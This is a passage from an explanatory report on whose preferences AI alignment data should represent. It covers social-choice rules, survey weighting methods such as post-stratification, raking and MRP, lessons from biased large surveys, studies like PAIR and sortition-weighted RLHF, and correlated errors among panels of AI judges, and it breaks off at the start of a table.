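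It is also unclear who the affected people are. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, which serves the person operating a system, from social alignment, which takes account of everyone else. The two differ because of externalities, or effects on people outside the exchange. For example, a restaurant owner who asks for fake reviews of a rival may be pleased with the answer, but the reviews would hurt the rival.

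A pool of users has experience with the product but leaves out people who avoid it because it serves them badly. A pool of citizens includes these people, along with many who have never thought about the subject of a given prompt. The people an answer discusses may have the most at stake but make up a tiny share of both pools. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from everyone the system will affect, including small children and animals, for whom someone else would have to speak. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) mentions projects that consult representative samples of society or the communities most affected, which can be very different groups.

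A pool that mirrored the world's population would be only about 4% American, and it might choose answers about religion or alcohol that most people in a particular country reject. A national pool, however, would impose one country's standards on users everywhere else. Separate pools for each country would reduce this conflict, but a model fitted to a national average wouldn't necessarily fit any region, age group or religion within the country. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, conclude from a survey of 70 works that researchers who claim to represent human disagreement must state whose preferences define success.

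The last step assumes that a developer can tell whether a pool mirrors the population, usually by checking its demographics. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* found that raters' values often predict their judgments better than demographics do. How well demographics predict ratings also depends on the subject. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), demographics predicted toxicity ratings strongly but safety ratings only weakly.

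Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, show how loosely quotas can define a public. They selected 145 PRISM participants to match American adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion, but didn't require them to live in the United States, so the panel included people from other countries. Even so, models trained on its judgments followed principles drawn up by a representative American panel better than models trained on everyone's judgments did. This suggests that demographic quotas can be useful even when they are an imperfect proxy for values, though with only one panel, the result may also be due to chance.

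A large random sample will resemble the population in its values as well as its ages, even if nobody measures either, as long as most of the people selected take part. Quotas based on values would require the developer to decide which values matter and to trust how people describe themselves. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest letting people elect raters or delegate their say to someone they trust. Elected raters would have the voters' consent, which a random sample lacks, but they might resemble the population less.

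### A minority that never wins

Suppose a developer recruits a perfectly representative pool, in which the same 20% of raters disagree with the other 80% on every item. If the entire pool votes on each item, the minority decides no labels. If random panels of five vote instead, the minority would decide about 6% of labels by chance, and fewer with larger panels.

If a different 20% of raters dissent on each item, the vote counts and labels match those from a pool where the same 20% always dissent, but everyone is on the winning side 80% of the time. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept a majority decision when they have other chances to be in the majority.

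A representative pool doesn't settle which rule to use, either. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Borda count puts Z first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and then compares the other two, puts X first. Ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest of three majorities that form a cycle, puts Y first. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with three or more options, any rule for combining rankings that meets a short list of reasonable conditions must let one voter dictate the result. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, notes that these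 conditions don't transfer directly to RLHF, which fits scores to choices instead of combining rankings. Gârbacea still concludes from the theorem that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral.

### Alternatives to a majority label

Some alternatives give the minority more influence, usually at the majority's expense. Suppose everyone gains one point from the answer they prefer and nothing from the other.

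| Method | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Answers in proportion to judgments | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Protect the worst-off group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A separate answer for each group | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Xu and colleagues recommend keeping the distribution of judgments by releasing each rater's judgment and, where a single decision is unavoidable, recording dissent beside it, as courts do. This preserves information but doesn't by itself change what users see. A model could instead give each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it, but this would be reckless for questions about drug doses and would often give people an answer they dislike. It could also present several views at once. That suits a question about abortion policy but not a request for a joke, because the model must either write the joke or refuse.

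Matching the overall distribution can also hide serious errors. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an option. A model that reverses the two groups' preferences still matches the overall 50–50 split. The developer has to choose whose distribution to match and, if the model presents several views, which ones to include.

**Protecting the worst-off group.** Xu and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains a model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. In the example above, the model would give each answer half the time, even if the minority were only 1% of the population. The result is easier to defend if a compromise is available. If a third answer gave everyone 0.7 points, the model would give that answer instead, and the average would fall only from 0.80 to 0.70. The developer still decides which groups to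 protect, and a group's average can hide a smaller minority within it.

**Personal or group-specific models.** Brodkey and colleagues point out that when two equally large groups want opposite answers, any single answer, or random mix of answers, yields half the possible benefit, while giving each group its own answer yields all of it. Doing so requires identifying each user's group, so users give up some privacy. Gârbacea argues that personalization helps minorities without making the majority worse off. That is plausible for length or technical detail, but not when the answer harms someone else.

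Gârbacea acknowledges that personalization may trap people in filter bubbles, lock in their current values or make them easier to manipulate. She proposes allowing personalization only within shared safety limits. Stray and colleagues would rather have one source that opposing groups trust than several that each serve one side. Developers who personalize their models still set the shared limits and choose the default for users they know nothing about.

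**Written principles.** In constitutional AI, an AI model judges answers by a list of principles, so raters don't vote on each item. A rule against demeaning people for their religion can protect a minority on every prompt, even if the minority would lose most of the votes. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues for seeking principles that people widely regard as fair, not the one true moral theory. But principles are general and can conflict. Halpern (2026) observes in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that someone must then use discretion, and that a constitution is itself a product of combined preferences. Coyne adds that an AI judge draws on its training text to interpret the principles, which gives the writers of that text some of the influence that raters would otherwise have had.

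The public can help write the principles that guide a model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which collected principles from a representative sample of Americans. A majority could still vote down a principle that a minority needs, and Anthropic itself decided to consult Americans. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes giving the public a say in a system's objectives and design as well as its data. Citizens could then choose the aggregation rule, but whoever convened them would first have to decide which citizens to invite.

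## Survey weights and representative panels

Once a developer has chosen a target population, they can bring a skewed rater pool closer to it by giving more weight to raters from underrepresented groups or by selecting a panel that already matches the population. Petrova and colleagues used the first method when they weighted HUMAINE's ranking by census shares. Pollsters use both, and their experience shows how well each works.

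### Post-stratification

Post-stratification gives every rater in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the pool

Suppose 25 raters from Group A and 75 from Group B judge the answer in the running example, and each group makes up half of the population. Each Group A rater gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.25 = 2, and each Group B rater gets 0.50 / 0.75 = 2/3. Without weights, 42.5% of the pool approves the answer. Weighting counts Group A's 80% approval and Group B's 30% equally, so overall approval rises to 55% and the verdict changes.

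The correction makes the result less precise because it now depends heavily on only 25 people. The statistician Leslie Kish measured this loss with the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the effective sample size is 100² / 133.3, or 75. The weighted pool of 100 is about as informative as 75 equally weighted raters, if judgments vary about as much within one group as within the other. The margin of error is roughly ten points either way, so the weighted approval of 55% doesn't establish whether a majority of the population approves.

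An evenly mixed pool of 100 would have had an effective sample size of 100. Dropping 50 Group B raters at random would also balance the groups, but it would leave only 50 raters. Weighting is therefore better than discarding raters, but worse than recruiting the right mix from the start.

The loss grows quickly as a group becomes rarer in the pool. If only one of the 100 raters came from Group A, that person would need a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 4. Weighted approval would be near 65% if that rater approved and near 15% if not.

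### Weighting a vote, a median, a mean and a training loss

The same weights work with every aggregation rule:

- **Vote:** add up the weights of the raters who approve, and accept the answer if they exceed half of the total weight.
- **Median:** sort the ratings from lowest to highest and add up their weights until the sum passes half of the total. The rating at that point is the weighted median.
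- **Mean:** multiply each rating by its rater's weight, add up the results and divide by the total weight.
- **Training loss:** multiply each comparison's loss by the weight of the rater who made it.

For a reward model, that loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice. Doubling a rater's weight has the same effect on the total loss as entering that rater's comparisons twice. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also weights examples in reward modeling, but it aims to build specialized models from mixed data rather than to match a population.

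| Result for 25 Group A and 75 Group B raters | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 42.5% | 55% |
| Median | 2 | 4 |
| Mean | 2.85 | 3.3 |
| Reward gap from pooled training | −0.30 | +0.20 |

In training, the developer should also divide each rater's weight by the number of comparisons that rater supplied, so that prolific raters don't undo the correction.

Weights work less well when each item has a small panel. In a pool with 25% from Group A, about 42% of three-person panels contain nobody from Group A, so weighting cannot add that group's views. Another 42% contain exactly one Group A rater, who alone decides the label because their weight of 2 exceeds the other two raters' combined 4/3. Across many similar items, the weighted votes would accept the answer about 55% of the time, close to the 57% for three-person panels from an evenly mixed pool, but the label on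 any one item often reflects one person's opinion. A developer who only needs to train a model would do better to weight the loss.

### Several traits at once

Most developers care about more than one trait. Post-stratification can handle several if the developer divides the population into cells, such as women aged 18 to 34 with a degree, and knows each cell's share of the population. Raking requires only the population totals for each trait separately. The developer adjusts the weights to match the totals for the first trait, then the second, and repeats the cycle until the weighted panel matches the population on every trait.

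Suppose also that 60 of the 100 raters are under 40, an age group that makes up half of the population. The table shows the weighted number of raters in each cell.

| | Pool | After matching groups | After matching ages | After many cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, under 40 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 32.6 |
| Group A, 40 and over | 5 | 10 | 15 | 17.4 |
| Group B, under 40 | 40 | 26.7 | 20 | 17.4 |
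| Group B, 40 and over | 35 | 23.3 | 35 | 32.6 |

Matching ages pushes Group A down to 45%, so the cycle has to repeat. When it finishes, each group and each age category makes up half of the total, and the effective sample size has fallen from 75 to 66. Raking also leaves Group A younger than Group B, as it was in the original pool. If age and group are unrelated in the population, each cell should be 25, and the raked weights are wrong for all four cells.

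Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) weighted real labels this way in *KorNAT*. They asked 6,174 Koreans about social issues, with an average of 219 responses per question, to build a reference distribution of opinion for testing language models. People aged 60 and over made up 11.47% of respondents but 19.96% of the population, so on age alone their answers would need a weight of 1.74. As a shortcut, they multiplied a joint weight for age and gender by other weights for education, region and income. Multiplying weights is exact only if the traits are unrelated. In the example above, it would leave Group A at 47% and people under 40 at 57%.

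Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) is designed for pools with few raters in some cells. It has three steps:

1. Fit a statistical model that predicts judgments from raters' traits and draws estimates for small cells toward those for similar people.
2. Use the model to predict the average judgment in every cell.
3. Average these predictions, with each cell counting according to its share of the population.

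If a cell contains two raters and both approve, simple post-stratification estimates approval in that cell at 100%. Suppose a model predicts 60% based on similar raters in other cells, and that prediction gets as much weight as eight raters. The estimate for the cell is then (2 × 100% + 8 × 60%) / 10, or 68%.

In the best-known demonstration of MRP, researchers ran a daily poll on the Xbox gaming platform during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. They collected over 750,000 responses, only 7% of them from women, according to Messy Matters' *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data*. *Forecasting with Nonrepresentative Polls* reports that the adjusted estimates were in line with those of leading analysts who combined hundreds of traditional polls. The sample's size helped, because weighting women up to half of the total would cut the effective sample size by about three-quarters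 but still leave nearly 200,000 responses. A rater pool of 100 people with the same share of women would have only seven women to learn from. A vote is also easier to predict from a few traits than a preference between two chatbot answers.

*The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, found that events in the 2012 election campaign changed who answered polls more than they changed how people intended to vote. A developer who sees raters' preferences shift between two rounds of labeling should likewise check whether the makeup of the rater pool changed.

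The choice of method usually matters less than the choice of traits. Pew Research Center's *Weighting Online Opt In Samples* (2018) tested raking, matching and propensity weighting on over 30,000 interviews with people who had volunteered for online panels. Matching picks the volunteers who most resemble the members of a representative sample, while propensity weighting gives more weight to people whose traits make them unlikely to volunteer. With 2,000 volunteers, raking had one percentage point less bias than matching. Matching overtook raking only at 3,500 volunteers and was never more than 0.3 points better, and propensity weighting never beat raking. An earlier comparison of nine volunteer samples suggests that the choice of traits matters. The least biased sample was weighted on party, ideology, voter registration and internet use as well as basic demographics, though it also went through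 a more complex procedure than raking alone.

### When weighting fails

No weight can represent a group with no raters. Four traits with five categories each create 625 combinations, or cells. Even if the population were spread evenly across them, a random pool of 1,000 raters would leave about a fifth of the cells empty. The developer can merge cells, rake on each trait's totals or use MRP, but all three assume that the missing people judge like some of those present.

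Cells with very few raters cause extreme weights. Developers can cap these weights, which makes the estimate more precise but undoes some of the correction. In the running example, capping Group A's weight at 1.5 would raise the effective sample size from 75 to about 85. But Group A would count for only 43% of the total, and approval would be 51% instead of 55%.

**Unmeasured traits.** Weights can't correct for a trait nobody recorded, such as religion. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the error, because those traits explained too little of how people voted. The same would apply to most preference labels, since demographic traits explain only a few percent of the variation in judgments in the datasets Wang and colleagues reanalysed.

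Weighting assumes that the raters recruited from a group judge as the rest of the group would. Suppose the 25 Group A raters are all graduates and 60% of them approve the answer, while 80% of Group A as a whole would. The weighted result is then 45%, so the answer fails, and hiring more Group A graduates wouldn't correct this.

Weighting can increase the error. Suppose the raters from each group approve more often than their group as a whole, at 95% in Group A and 40% in Group B. The unweighted pool gives 54%, close to the true 55%, because the raters' higher approval offsets the shortage of Group A raters. Weighting corrects only the shortage, so the result rises to 67.5%. Pew Research Center describes two studies of volunteer samples in which demographic weighting often reduced bias only slightly and sometimes made it worse.

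Weighting also relies on raters describing themselves accurately. If five of the 25 people who say they are in Group A are actually in Group B, weighted approval falls from 55% to 50%, which is no longer a majority. Careless judgments are also a problem. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that methods for making volunteer samples more representative assume accurate responses, while commercial online samples contain a good deal of measurement error.

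### Large pools with small biases

A developer might hope that a very large pool makes up for these faults. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why it usually doesn't. The difference between a sample's average and the population's average always equals

ρ · √((1 − *f*)/*f*) · σ

Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of people's answers. The data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. If people with one opinion are slightly more likely to take part, ρ differs from zero. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any sample, however the researcher collected it.

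A tiny correlation can cause a large error when the population is large. Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. In a sample of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, the square root is 9.95 and σ is about 0.5. The error is therefore about 2.5 percentage points, which is also the typical error of a random sample of 400. A margin of error calculated from the sample size alone would be less than a tenth of a point.

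In the running example, a pool of a million raters with 25% from Group A would still underestimate approval by 12.5 points. A random sample of only 16 people from the population would typically come as close to the true value. The pool's bias-adjusted effective sample size is therefore 16, which differs from Kish's effective sample size because Kish's ignores bias.

Weights can reduce the correlation ρ, but uneven weights also increase the factor that multiplies it. In the running example, that factor grows by 15%, so weighting helps only if it lowers ρ by more than about 13%. It easily does so in the example, because group membership is the only source of bias. With real volunteers, nobody knows each person's chance of taking part, and Meng doubts that estimated weights can bring ρ close to that of a random sample.

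### The vaccine surveys

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. They checked three weighted surveys of COVID-19 vaccination among American adults against official records.

| Survey | Typical responses | Overestimate in May 2021 | Weighting traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | Age, gender, state and some attributes from Facebook |
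| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points | Age, sex, state, education, race or ethnicity, household size |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4 points | Age, gender, education, race, region, income, metropolitan status and, in some waves, party |

After weighting, the Facebook survey still had an effective sample size of about 170,000 by Kish's measure, but this fell below 10 when Bradley and colleagues accounted for bias.

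Traits missing from the weights explain part of the error. Adults with no more than a high-school education were less likely to have had the vaccine, and they made up only 21% of the weighted Facebook sample, compared with 39% of the population. But the Census survey did weight by education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Its respondents may have differed from other people in politics or in how rural their areas were, and its weights included neither.

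Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, its error grew from one percentage point to two. The Facebook survey overestimated the vaccination rate by 11 points at the time. Ipsos had recruited people by mail from a list of postal addresses and given tablets and internet access to those who weren't online. Removing the 21 people in the wave who had been given tablets and access raised its estimated vaccination rate by half a point.

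*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found similar errors in India, where a weighted survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a survey about a tenth its size. Smaller surveys can also be inaccurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with vaccination records and found a median error of 9.8 points.

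Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, replied to its critics in *Big data, big problems*. They accepted that it overestimated vaccination, but said it should be judged on how well it tracked trends and compared places, because they had built it to do that. By early May 2021, its ranking of states had a correlation of 0.8 with official figures. They calculated that a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as well that summer. Bradley and colleagues also found that the ranking had improved by May, but pointed out that the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, so its bias affected trends too.

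Developers who collect preference data mostly need to know which answer or model is better, not its exact approval rate. Suppose Group A makes up 25% of the pool instead of 50%. If Group A's approval of two answers is 50 and 45 points higher than Group B's, the skew lowers their scores by 12.5 and 11.25 points, so the ranking can change only if the answers were within 1.25 points of each other. But if Group A prefers one answer by 50 points and Group B prefers the other by 50 points, the skew shifts the gap between the scores by 25 points. A skewed pool can therefore rank models well when they differ mainly in quality, but rank answers poorly when the groups want opposite things.

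There are also no outside records to check raters' preferences against, as there are for vaccinations. Meng notes that researchers can't estimate a sample's data defect correlation from the sample alone, because it includes nobody who stayed out. A developer could still commission a small random sample of the population to judge some of the same items and use their judgments as a benchmark for the larger pool.

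### PAIR: copying labels to match a population

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied survey weights to training data by copying labels. In Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), the developer calculates post-stratification weights, multiplies them all by a convenient constant, rounds them to whole numbers and includes each label that many times. In the running example, multiplying the weights 2 and 2/3 by 1.5 gives 3 and 1, so each Group A judgment would appear three times and each Group B judgment once. The copies would bring the dataset to 150 labels, but its effective size would still be 75.

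Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets that real people had labeled as offensive or not, and as hate speech or not. They invented two types of rater, each making up half of the population. If a share *p* of the real raters had called a tweet offensive, a lenient rater did so with probability *p* − β and a strict one with probability *p* + β, within the limits of 0 and 1. They varied β from 5 to 30 percentage points and created four datasets:

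| Dataset | Lenient labels per tweet | Strict labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each included twice |

They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on each dataset. For offensive language, they compared the model's predicted probabilities with the share of real raters who had applied the label. The two unbalanced datasets produced larger errors as β grew, while the adjusted one did about as well as the representative one. The F1 score, which rates yes-or-no predictions, barely differed between datasets. A developer who looked only at F1 would have missed the effect of the rater pool, because a shift in probability changes a yes-or-no prediction only near the cutoff.

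PAIR didn't improve the results for hate speech. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label, which raters applied in only 16.7% of cases, and to the design of the simulation. The benchmark probably contributed too. If 10% of the real raters call a tweet hateful and β is 20 points, the strict type's rate is 30% and the lenient type's is 0%, because it can't go lower. A balanced pool then gives 15%, while a pool with two lenient raters for every strict one gives 10%, the same as the benchmark. The test could therefore penalize the representative pool for rare labels. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only tweets to which 40% to 60% of the real raters had applied the label, where the limits of 0% and 100% don't matter, the adjusted data did better than the unbalanced data for both labels.

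The simulation assumes that only a rater's type affects the labels, that the developer knows everyone's type, and that the raters in the pool judge exactly like others of their type. Weighting works under these conditions. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that they created each dataset only once, so some differences may be due to chance. Their results show that training can preserve a correct adjustment, but not that weighting by census traits would produce one for a real pool.

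### Selecting a panel by lottery

In Democratic Preference Optimization, Sana and colleagues select a representative panel of 145 PRISM participants and compare it with weights based on the same targets. Their selection method borrows from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by a lottery with quotas. The developer sets a range for each category, such as the number of panelists with a degree, and considers every panel that fits all the ranges. The leximin algorithm then assigns probabilities to these panels so that the lowest selection probability among raters is as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Raters with the same traits have the same chance of being selected.

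Sana and colleagues allowed each quota to deviate by up to 10% from its target share. The largest panel they could form that matched all seven traits had 145 of the 1,394 raters with usable data. They drew one panel of this size and trained a model only on its members' comparisons. They trained a second model on all 1,394 raters, weighting each by the chance of being selected. In both cases, they divided each rater's weight by the number of comparisons the rater had supplied, so that prolific raters wouldn't count for more. They trained a third model on every comparison without weights, and a fourth on comparisons from PRISM's own subset of 230 raters chosen to represent the US.

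They started from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta without chat training, and trained each version with DPO. They evaluated the results using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans drew up for Collective Constitutional AI. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Wins against the unweighted full pool | Average score (0–4) |
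|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 61.8% | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | Not reported | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 52.0% | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | – | 1.93 |
| No training | – | – | Not reported | 1.49 |

The order was the same for two smaller Llama models. Sana and colleagues conclude that choosing a representative panel works better than correcting the data afterward.

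### Why would a panel beat its own weights?

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own proof. Let *L*ᵢ be the average loss on rater *i*'s comparisons and πᵢ that rater's chance of being selected. A panel's loss is the average of its 145 members' losses. Since rater *i* is on the panel a share πᵢ of the time, the panel's expected loss over many lotteries is

(1/145) · (π₁*L*₁ + π₂*L*₂ + … )

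The weighted version uses exactly this loss. It is also at least as precise as the panel by Kish's measure. The chances add up to 145 and none exceeds 1, so their squares add up to at most 145, and the effective sample size is at least 145² / 145 = 145. The weighted version should therefore reflect the same preferences as the average panel, with no more noise. Yet the panel won 61.8% of comparisons against the full pool, and the weighted version won only 52.0%.

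Panels with equal expected losses can still produce models of different quality, because training minimizes the loss on one particular panel, and a model can fit 145 people more closely than 1,394. But a closer fit doesn't explain why the model should better follow principles written by other people.

Repeated training on the same data is a more likely cause. Every model received 3,538 updates, which meant two passes over the full dataset, about 12 over the US subset, and about 20 over the panel's much smaller dataset. The models' ranking follows the number of passes. Since the starting model had no chat training, repeated training on fewer conversations could have made its answers clearer or better organized, whoever the raters were.

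Sana and colleagues noticed that the models trained on the smaller datasets had changed more, so they retrained those models for fewer steps to match the size of the change in the others. The ranking stayed the same, with slightly smaller gaps. But training the panel's model still involved about 12 passes over its data, so this check doesn't rule out an effect of repetition.

The comparison with the unweighted pool also changes two things at once. Only the weighted version equalizes the influence of prolific and occasional raters, so part of the small 52.0% advantage may have nothing to do with demographics. The training code rescales the weights within each small batch of comparisons, so training only approximates the loss in the proof.

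Chance may also have raised the panel's win rate. The 95% interval of 60.2% to 63.4% covers only uncertainty in the rankings GPT-5.2 produced, not uncertainty from selecting the 145 panel members in a single lottery.

The most useful control would be a random panel of 145 raters, drawn without quotas. It would supply about as many comparisons, so a model trained for the same number of updates would make about as many passes over the data. The paper's appendix compares the models at three sizes and reports checks on the judge, but includes no such panel. If models trained on several random panels also won about 62% of comparisons, the benefit would come from the smaller dataset. If they won about half, and models trained on several panels drawn with quotas won more, representation would be the better explanation.

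Only 56 of the 145 panelists were in the US, and 27 were in the UK. The quotas matched American adults on religion and education, but a British Protestant with a degree doesn't necessarily judge like an American one. The panel's model still beat the one trained on PRISM's US subset in 57.6% of comparisons. Living in the US may matter less than the seven traits, or the difference in training may have outweighed the effect of living there, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

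The choice of judge also adds uncertainty. GPT-5.2 ranked the answers fairly consistently across its five attempts, and neither their order nor their length had much effect, but this doesn't show that the public would agree with its rankings. Although the principles came from a representative group of Americans, GPT-5.2 interpreted them for each of the 3,000 questions and judged which answer followed them best.

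## Pools of AI raters

Sana and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the only judge in their evaluation, so their rater pool had one member. When AI models supply the labels, a developer chooses the raters directly instead of taking whoever applies, but the choice still affects the result.

Each group in an AI pool is a combination of a model and a prompt. Models differ by developer and version. Prompts differ in the wording of the question, any written principles and any persona, such as an instruction to answer as a Black woman. Two pools that use the same model can therefore differ in composition. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked an open OpenAI model what percentage of women would find various comments toxic. Adding definitions and examples to the prompt shifted the model's estimates enough to reverse the direction of its average error.

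### Why nine judges can count as fewer than two

Asking one model the same question many times averages out the random variation in its answers, but any fixed tendency remains. Using a panel of different models can also cancel out some of their individual tendencies, as long as they don't all err on the same items.

Suppose *n* judges' errors each have variance *v*, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *r*. The variance of their mean is

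*v* · [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

With *m* independent judges, it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Nine judges with an error correlation (*r*) of 0.6 count as 9/5.8, or about 1.6, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the effective number above 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If a model always gives the same answer, *r* is 1 and a thousand repetitions count as one judge. This formula measures the loss from correlation, unlike Kish's effective sample size, used earlier for survey weights, which measures the loss from unequal weights.

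The formula describes a mean, but correlation also weakens a majority vote. Suppose nine judges share a bias toward long answers that makes them all wrong on 20% of items. On the remaining items, each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, so each judge is right 72% of the time overall. If their errors were fully independent at that accuracy, the majority would be right on about 92% of items, but this panel's majority is right on only 80%. The error correlation is 0.64, and the effective number of judges is 1.5. Because the vote is 9–0 whenever the shared bias misleads the panel, about 39% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong.

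A low average correlation can also be misleading. If errors correlate at 0.9 within a group of five of the nine judges and at 0 for every other pair, the average over all pairs is 0.25 and the effective number of judges is 3. But those five form a majority, so a mistake they share becomes the label. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) found in experiments that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

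### How strongly models' errors are correlated

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

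Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Many models choose a tempting wrong option, as many people would. If the answer key is wrong, the most accurate models will all be marked wrong for the same correct answer.

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large AI judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. Their panels did better across six datasets, according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli tested nine newer models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. Kohli also tested panels on pairs of chatbot answers in which one answer was known to be better, as did Hossain and colleagues.

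| Panel | Task | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | Sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72% |
| The same nine models (Kohli) | Answer pairs | 0.44 | 2.0 | 93% |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | Answer pairs | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Answer pairs | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
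| Those three and three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | Answer pairs | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| Those six and the five small models with one prompt each (Hossain and colleagues) | Answer pairs | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

A panel with a high effective number of judges isn't necessarily accurate. The three leading models count as only 1.4 judges, but they were right far more often than the ten small-model judges. Those ten tied on 13% of pairs, and ties were counted as wrong, but the gap remains large even after allowing for this.

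In Kohli's sentence test, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9%. If models with the same accuracy had made independent errors, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right 63% of the time. Human raters' errors were also correlated, since some sentences divide or mislead almost everyone, but ten human labels were equivalent to 5.8 independent labels on these items, compared with 2.2 for the nine models.

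Choosing models from different companies helped less than one might expect. Kohli found the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9. Weighting the judges' votes by accuracy barely helped. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on every dataset, but a developer needs reliable labels to identify it.

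The correlations among the most accurate judges may be overstated. If 3% of the reference labels were wrong and the judges made independent errors 5% of the time, their measured error correlation would be 0.33. Hossain and colleagues showed that randomly changing labels hardly affected the correlation among their ten small-model judges, but those judges made many more errors of their own.

Their three leading models had a similar correlation, 0.60, on a dataset of human safety preferences, where they agreed with the recorded label only 71% of the time on average. When judgments depend on values, models may make the same "error" because they share a standard that differs from the human raters'. Adding more judges that share this standard has much the same effect as hiring more people from Group A.

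Correlation also makes comparisons between systems look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 answer pairs from one category and had ten judges vote on each pair. The difference between systems was significant in 79% of the samples when the test treated the 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52% when it treated each pair as one observation.

### Judges and related models

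AI raters often judge answers written by models in their own pool or by closely related models. Kim and colleagues show how this can distort scores even if a rater has no preference for the style of related models. If a rater makes the same mistake as the model it is judging, it marks the mistake as correct. Raters therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

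A judge from the Qwen family may often choose Qwen's answers because they are better, so researchers studying open-ended answers have to separate favoritism from quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. It used four families of open models, each with one judge and one answer-writing model of different sizes, so no judge assessed its own work. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders.

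| Family that wrote the answer | Wins with a judge from that family | Wins with the other three judges | Difference in points |
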